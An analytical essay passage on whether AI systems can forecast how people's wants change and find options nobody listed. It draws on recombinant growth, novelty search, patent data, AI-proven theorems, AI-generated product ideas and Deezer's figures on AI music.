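A better experiment would follow the same people long enough for their preferences to change. Researchers might recruit 3,000 people, record what they like and buy, and track them for two years. At the start, they would use each forecasting method to estimate the probability that each person would choose particular options after six months, one year and two years. They would preregister the forecasts and scoring rules, and keep the forecasts sealed so that they could not affect anyone's choices. They could also make a second set of forecasts, updated as news arrived, as ConsumerSim did. Comparing the two sets would help separate failures to foresee events from failures to predict how people would respond to them.

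The options should include products that designers create after the models' training data ends. Some forecasters would receive a description of each product and predict who will still want it after using it for a month. Others would list at the start the kinds of product, not yet on sale anywhere, that they expect people to be buying in two years. Independent judges could compare these lists with what later succeeded. They would have to count wrong guesses as well as right ones, since a long enough list will include a successful product by luck.

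Participants should spend real money, because the twins built by Park and colleagues predicted choices with real stakes poorly. The researchers should measure final preferences twice, two weeks apart, to estimate how much of the error is noise. They should also score how well each method predicts changes, not just final preferences, because a method that always predicts no change can look accurate. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, 68% to 85% of people, depending on the question, gave the same answer four weeks later.

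These tests need human forecasters for comparison. Participants could forecast their own preferences, as people did for HorizonBench, and close friends, shop buyers and professional trend forecasters could also forecast the participants' preferences. Researchers can already use HorizonBench's released data to test whether people overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones, an error economists call projection bias.

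The researchers could measure social influence by dividing participants into separate groups that see only their own members' choices, as Music Lab did. They could also show the forecasts to half of the groups to measure how much the forecasts changed the results.

If models accurately forecast how people's wants changed over two years, including wants for products that nobody had described at the start, their success would refute the claim that nobody can know wants in advance, at least for that period. Poor forecasts would be less conclusive, because a later model with better data might succeed.

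## New combinations and optimisation over listed variables

Nobody can test a forecast of demand for a new product until somebody has thought of the product. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1911 that entrepreneurs create new products by making "new combinations" of existing things. His combinations also included new methods of production, new markets, new sources of materials and new ways of organising an industry. He thought that producers usually start the process and teach consumers to want the results. On his account, innovation changes both the options and people's preferences among them.

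The two changes cause different problems for an AI system, and the evidence on each is very different. Critics of optimisation appeal to both, but often treat them as one.

### How combinations multiply

Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth on this idea in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). Researchers pair existing ideas, and some pairs become new ideas that they can pair in turn. Ten ideas make 45 pairs. If a third of those become new ideas, researchers have 25 ideas, which make 300 pairs, 255 of them untried. If a third of the untried pairs succeed, they have 110 ideas and 5,695 untried pairs. The number of pairs soon outgrows any economy's capacity to develop them. In the model, growth therefore comes to depend on how much people spend on making promising combinations usable.

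The number of combinations of any size grows even faster. Twenty components have 1,048,576 subsets (2<sup>20</sup>, counting the empty one), and each additional component doubles that number. At one test per second, a machine would test every subset of 20 components in about 12 days but would need nearly 36 million years for 50.

Finding the best subset of a list of components is a search problem. Adding a component makes the best subset harder to find, but it doesn't change how good any existing subset is. Engineers can make progress by using faster computers, learning from earlier tests, or ruling out large groups of subsets at once.

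### When the score changes

None of this helps when people start to value a feature that the score leaves out. Suppose a tape machine manufacturer scores each design by adding its marks out of ten for sound and recording, and customers then start to value portability as much as either.

| Design | Sound | Recording | Portability | Score without portability | Score with portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
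| Tape deck | 7 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Pocket player | 6 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 15 |

An optimiser that uses the old score will wrongly choose the deck, no matter how many designs it tests or how fast it runs.

Correcting the score is easier when the necessary data already exist. The manufacturer probably listed each machine's weight and dimensions in its old catalogue, so it could work out portability from those figures once it learned that customers now cared about it. The music service in the first section would have to start collecting a new kind of data, because nothing in its existing data showed which songs followed the listener's walking pace.

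### Uses that nobody can list

In *Economics for a creative world* (2014), Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance the variables that an economy's future will depend on. They distinguish this from chaos, where forecasters know the right variables but can't measure them precisely enough. In one standard chaotic equation, an error in the 16th decimal place ruins the forecast after about 50 steps. In an economy, they say, the variables themselves change, because each innovation creates opportunities that did not exist before. They call the innovations within reach at a given time the "adjacent possible". Powered flight, for example, was out of reach in the 1860s but within reach by 1900, when engines had become light and powerful enough.

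They claim that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver. Somebody can use one as an antenna for a short-wave radio, but nobody could have listed that use in 1850 without anticipating radio. They also describe Yusuke Ohki, whose 2,000 books cluttered his Tokyo apartment until he scanned them into his iPad. Apple was probably not thinking about crowded Tokyo apartments when it designed the iPad, but Ohki turned the idea into a company, BookScan, which soon had competitors.

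The claim about listing is doubtful if taken literally. A program that prints every string of up to 40 letters and spaces will eventually print "as an antenna for a short wave radio", even if nobody has invented radio. But the list would have about 2 × 10<sup>57</sup> entries, and no reader in 1850 could have told that this entry was useful. Koppl and colleagues take a better version of the argument from the economist Ulrich Witt, who holds that no algorithm can replace the interpretation by which people tell combinations that make sense from those that don't. They assert this substantial claim without proving it, and language models now do some of this interpreting.

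Their examples also blur the difference between a new use and a new want. Ohki wanted more room at home, which is not a new want. A system whose objective was to give people what they want could have counted BookScan as a success as soon as somebody tried it. Thinking of BookScan was a very hard search problem, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences had changed.

Teppo Felin, one of Koppl's co-authors, later applied the argument to AI. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) describe AI as backward-looking because it predicts from existing data. They argue that people form theories that go beyond the data and then run experiments to produce new data. They call the gap between what somebody believes and what the data support a "data-belief asymmetry", and their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1900, a forecaster with only the record of earlier attempts would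 have predicted more failures. The Wright brothers believed flight was possible and collected the data they lacked, in part by testing about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

This helps explain why a system trained only on past purchases might overlook a new product. But the argument concerns how a system learns, not what it optimises. The Wrights had a fixed goal, controlled flight, and their difficulty was finding a machine that achieved it. An AI system that proposes designs, tests them and learns from the results also produces new data. Hunter, in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, disputes the claim that AI models are inherently unable to form causal theories.

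Felin and Holweg also compare how much language people and models need. A child hears roughly 36.5 million words in its first five years, while developers trained the leading models of early 2024 on an estimated 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. This is good evidence that people and models learn differently, but needing more data does not mean that models cannot produce anything new.

### Searching without a list or a goal

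An objective can cover options that nobody has listed. The description "eight notes, each from the same 12 pitches" covers 429,981,696 melodies, and a rule that scores melodies by their notes can score one that nobody has written. A music service could similarly train its model on recordings instead of labels such as "folk", and the model could then respond to any audible property of a song. It would still miss the songs that follow Mira's walking pace, because their appeal depends on how they relate to her steps. To score them, it would also need data from the motion sensor in her phone. A more general description covers many more options, but engineers still have to choose which variables it includes.

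A search can also proceed without a goal, at least for a while. In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved programs to steer simulated robots through mazes where the route to the exit first led away from it. When they rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, the robots tended to get stuck in dead ends close to it. In "novelty search", they instead rewarded robots for finishing far from where others had finished. On the harder maze, novelty search found a way out in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when they rewarded closeness to the exit.

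Novelty search still maximises a fixed measure, which Lehman and Stanley based on each robot's final position in the maze. When they opened the outer wall, robots could earn rewards by wandering off into empty space, and the method lost most of its advantage. A search for novel products would have the same problem, since most unusual combinations are useless. Novelty search can find options that nobody listed, but somebody still has to judge which are worth having.

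Economists have also studied how people should revise their beliefs when they discover a possibility they had never considered. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the old possibilities should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Suppose a record label gives folk a 60% chance of producing next year's biggest hit and jazz a 40% chance. If it then hears about the walking-pace songs and gives them a 25% chance, folk falls to 45% and jazz to 30%, so folk is still one and a half times as likely as jazz. In a later version of the theory, people can set aside some probability for outcomes they cannot yet describe.

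An AI system could use this rule to keep its beliefs consistent as its list of possibilities grows, but not to work out that walking-pace songs should get 25% or to guess what it will discover next. The 2013 theory also assumes that a discovery leaves people's ranking of familiar outcomes unchanged, but somebody who comes to value portability may well change which of two familiar tape decks she prefers.

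### What patents show

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to test the idea that inventions recombine existing technologies. Patent examiners describe what is new in each invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. One code, for example, is for using superconductors above 30 kelvin to measure or test things. Most patents (77%) had at least two codes, and the share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%.

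Inventors produced new combinations of codes at a steady rate of about 60 for every 100 patents, while new codes became rare after about 1870. Inventors are unlikely to run out of combinations, because 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs. Most pairs remain untried, partly because many would have little use, as Youn and colleagues point out.

The patents are strong evidence that inventors mostly recombine existing technologies, but they can't show how often an invention led people to value something new, because the codes describe how inventions work, not why anyone would want them. The patents are also weaker evidence than they first appear against the premise that innovators keep adding features nobody could have listed. The vocabulary needed to describe two centuries of inventions seems to have been nearly complete by 1900, but much of this is hindsight. Whenever the Patent Office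 adds a code, it also reclassifies older patents that used the technology. A code from 1980 can therefore end up on a patent from 1890, which makes the vocabulary of 1890 look richer than it was.

### Discovery with a checker

AI systems have made their clearest discoveries where a computer can check the answer. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the system builds on those that score well. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, and the best earlier method, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, takes 49.

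AI has since settled a more general version of this problem. Mathematicians use an exponent, ω, to measure how hard it is to multiply large grids of numbers. Doubling the length of each side multiplies the work by 2<sup>ω</sup>, which is 8 for the textbook method and 7 for Strassen's. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI has proved the best possible exponent is 9/4, which means that doubling the side multiplies the work by about 4.8.

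OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026, is a better test of whether AI can produce something nobody had listed. The conjecture concerns equations such as x − y = 2, in which the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Some sets of these equations conflict. For example, x − y = 2 and y − z = 1 imply that x − z = 3, so no solution to both can also satisfy x − z = 4. The conjecture is that even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

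The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. The proof depends on a "code", a way of writing down a solution with so much redundancy that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few places. In messages that her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published the next day, she called the proof's code a "completely new bizarre code" and "alien craziness" (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). After studying it with colleagues for several weeks, she described it as "Hadamard with a noise test", according to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. The Hadamard code is old, and earlier attempts to prove the conjecture with it had failed. An expert who at first found the construction alien could later describe it as a known code with an addition, much as Schumpeter's account would suggest.

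Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 200 days to read at a line per second without a break. Human experts had not listed this code, and the models found it while working towards a fixed goal, a valid proof of a given statement. This refutes the broadest version of the argument, in which a system with a fixed objective can never find anything that nobody had listed. But the goal stayed the same throughout. Lean, the program that checked the proof, accepts or rejects a proof by rules that do not depend on whether anyone likes it, so people can trust results that they could never read.

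Even in mathematics, correctness is only part of what people want. Moshkovitz complained that OpenAI's paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and thought there might be another proof that used a more natural code. Some researchers also wanted to prove results themselves. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of an AI proof. Lean does not measure clarity or the satisfaction of finding a proof oneself. Mathematicians may come to value both more highly now that AI can supply correct proofs, which would change how they judge a piece of mathematics.

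### Ideas that people have to judge

No program can check whether people will want a new product, so for *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues asked potential customers. They took 200 ideas that MBA students had produced in 2021 for products to sell to college students for $50 or less, such as a high-heeled shoe that converts for walking. They had GPT-4, a 2023 model, produce 200 more. About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea without knowing its source.

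| | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4, shown six good past ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Average novelty rating | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity between ideas | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated ideas and 1 for ideas with the same meaning. Of the 40 ideas that people were most willing to buy, 35 came from GPT-4. Better writing did not explain GPT-4's lead, since people were no more willing to buy the students' products after a model had rewritten the descriptions.

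An old model's ideas were therefore more appealing than the students' but much more alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes the same trade-off in fiction, where Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from AI improved individual stories but made different writers' stories more similar. Terwiesch and colleagues found that most of the later models they tried produced more varied ideas than GPT-4, although one repeatedly produced ideas for desk organisers. They also found that a pool of ideas from four companies' models was nearly as varied as the students' ideas, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

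Whether the sameness matters depends on what the models leave out, and the evidence on this conflicts. In the study of student products, people were less willing to buy a student's idea the further it was from the nearest AI idea, which suggests the models mostly left out ideas that few people wanted. But Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, found that human ideas in regions AI rarely reached were as good as other human ideas, or better. They compared college admissions essays, solutions to a personal problem and unusual uses for everyday objects, using nine measures that included creativity ratings and the essay writers' later grades.

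The task about everyday objects, in which people and models listed unusual uses for a brick, is close to the question about the screwdriver. Many answers involved building something or holding something down, but one person suggested grinding the brick up to make dye. Moon and colleagues compared lists from 240 people with lists from 66 models, and the people's ideas went well beyond those of all the models combined. The further a person's ideas were from anything the models had suggested, the more original human judges found them. The models could list new uses, but they missed many that people thought of. This is evidence of a gap in present models, but it does not prove that no algorithm could fill it.

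The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. An idea can be original without being something a student would pay for. Neither study measured what people would come to want after living with a product, so neither can show whether the unusual ideas would have created new tastes. If an idea would create a new taste, a company that picks ideas by purchase intent could discard it before anyone develops that taste. The studies do not show how often this happens.

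### AI music and a feature that became important

Music services offer evidence from a real market, though fraudulent streams make it harder to interpret. The French streaming service Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same share were fraudulent today, genuine listening to AI music would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

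The figures don't show that AI is unable to produce songs that people want. Deezer removes the AI-generated tracks it detects from its recommendations and keeps them out of its editorial playlists, so its listeners are much less likely to come across them. It also says that most people who upload these tracks intend to commit fraud, in which case they had little reason to make music that anyone would enjoy.

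Deezer (2026) published figures in November suggesting that people do listen to AI music elsewhere. Of more than 53,000 people who joined the service in October, most of them from competitors, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In an Ipsos survey, 74% of people who use streaming services thought they had none. These were different groups, and a single track was enough to count someone in the 57%, but many listeners have probably saved AI music without realising it.

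In the same survey, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI-generated music, and 41% wanted to filter it out. Yet in an earlier blind test with two AI songs and one real one, 97% of people could not tell which was which. Many listeners therefore care about who made a song as well as how it sounds. Companies had little reason to record in their music catalogues whether a human had made each track until AI could make music too. This is a real case of a feature becoming important after companies had designed their systems.

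A company can sometimes add a missing variable fairly quickly. Deezer built a detector for AI music, began to label such music in June 2025, and plans to let users exclude it from their searches. The detector could find signs of AI that most listeners could not hear. But Deezer had no reason to look for those signs until people began to care whether music was made by AI, and optimising its old measures better would not have given it one.

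### Who decides what counts as a problem

The economist Diane Coyle argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that once a technology has solved a problem cheaply, growth comes from unsolved problems that people care about. Printing changed the world but now accounts for 0.5% of Britain's GDP, though a scribe in 1450 might have predicted that it would come to drive the economy. Coyle writes that most economic studies of AI examine how much it could raise productivity, and few cover what the extra productivity will be for. She expects value to shift towards relationships and perhaps handmade goods. The survey answers about AI music fit that prediction, though they don't show that listeners would pay more for human work.

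Coyle describes growth as solving "new human-defined problems", which could mean that people have to find the problems or that people decide which ones matter. Some evidence suggests that people are still better at finding a wide range of problems. When Terwiesch and colleagues had a 2024 model propose products for needs that students had already identified, its ideas became much more varied. They also reanalysed another team's data and found that lists of unmet needs were more alike when people had used AI to write them. Newer models might close that gap.

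An AI system cannot determine which problems matter just by searching better. It could identify that people in Tokyo are short of space and propose scanning their books. Whether the extra room is worth giving up the printed copies depends on what the residents care about, and some of them may learn this only after the books are gone.
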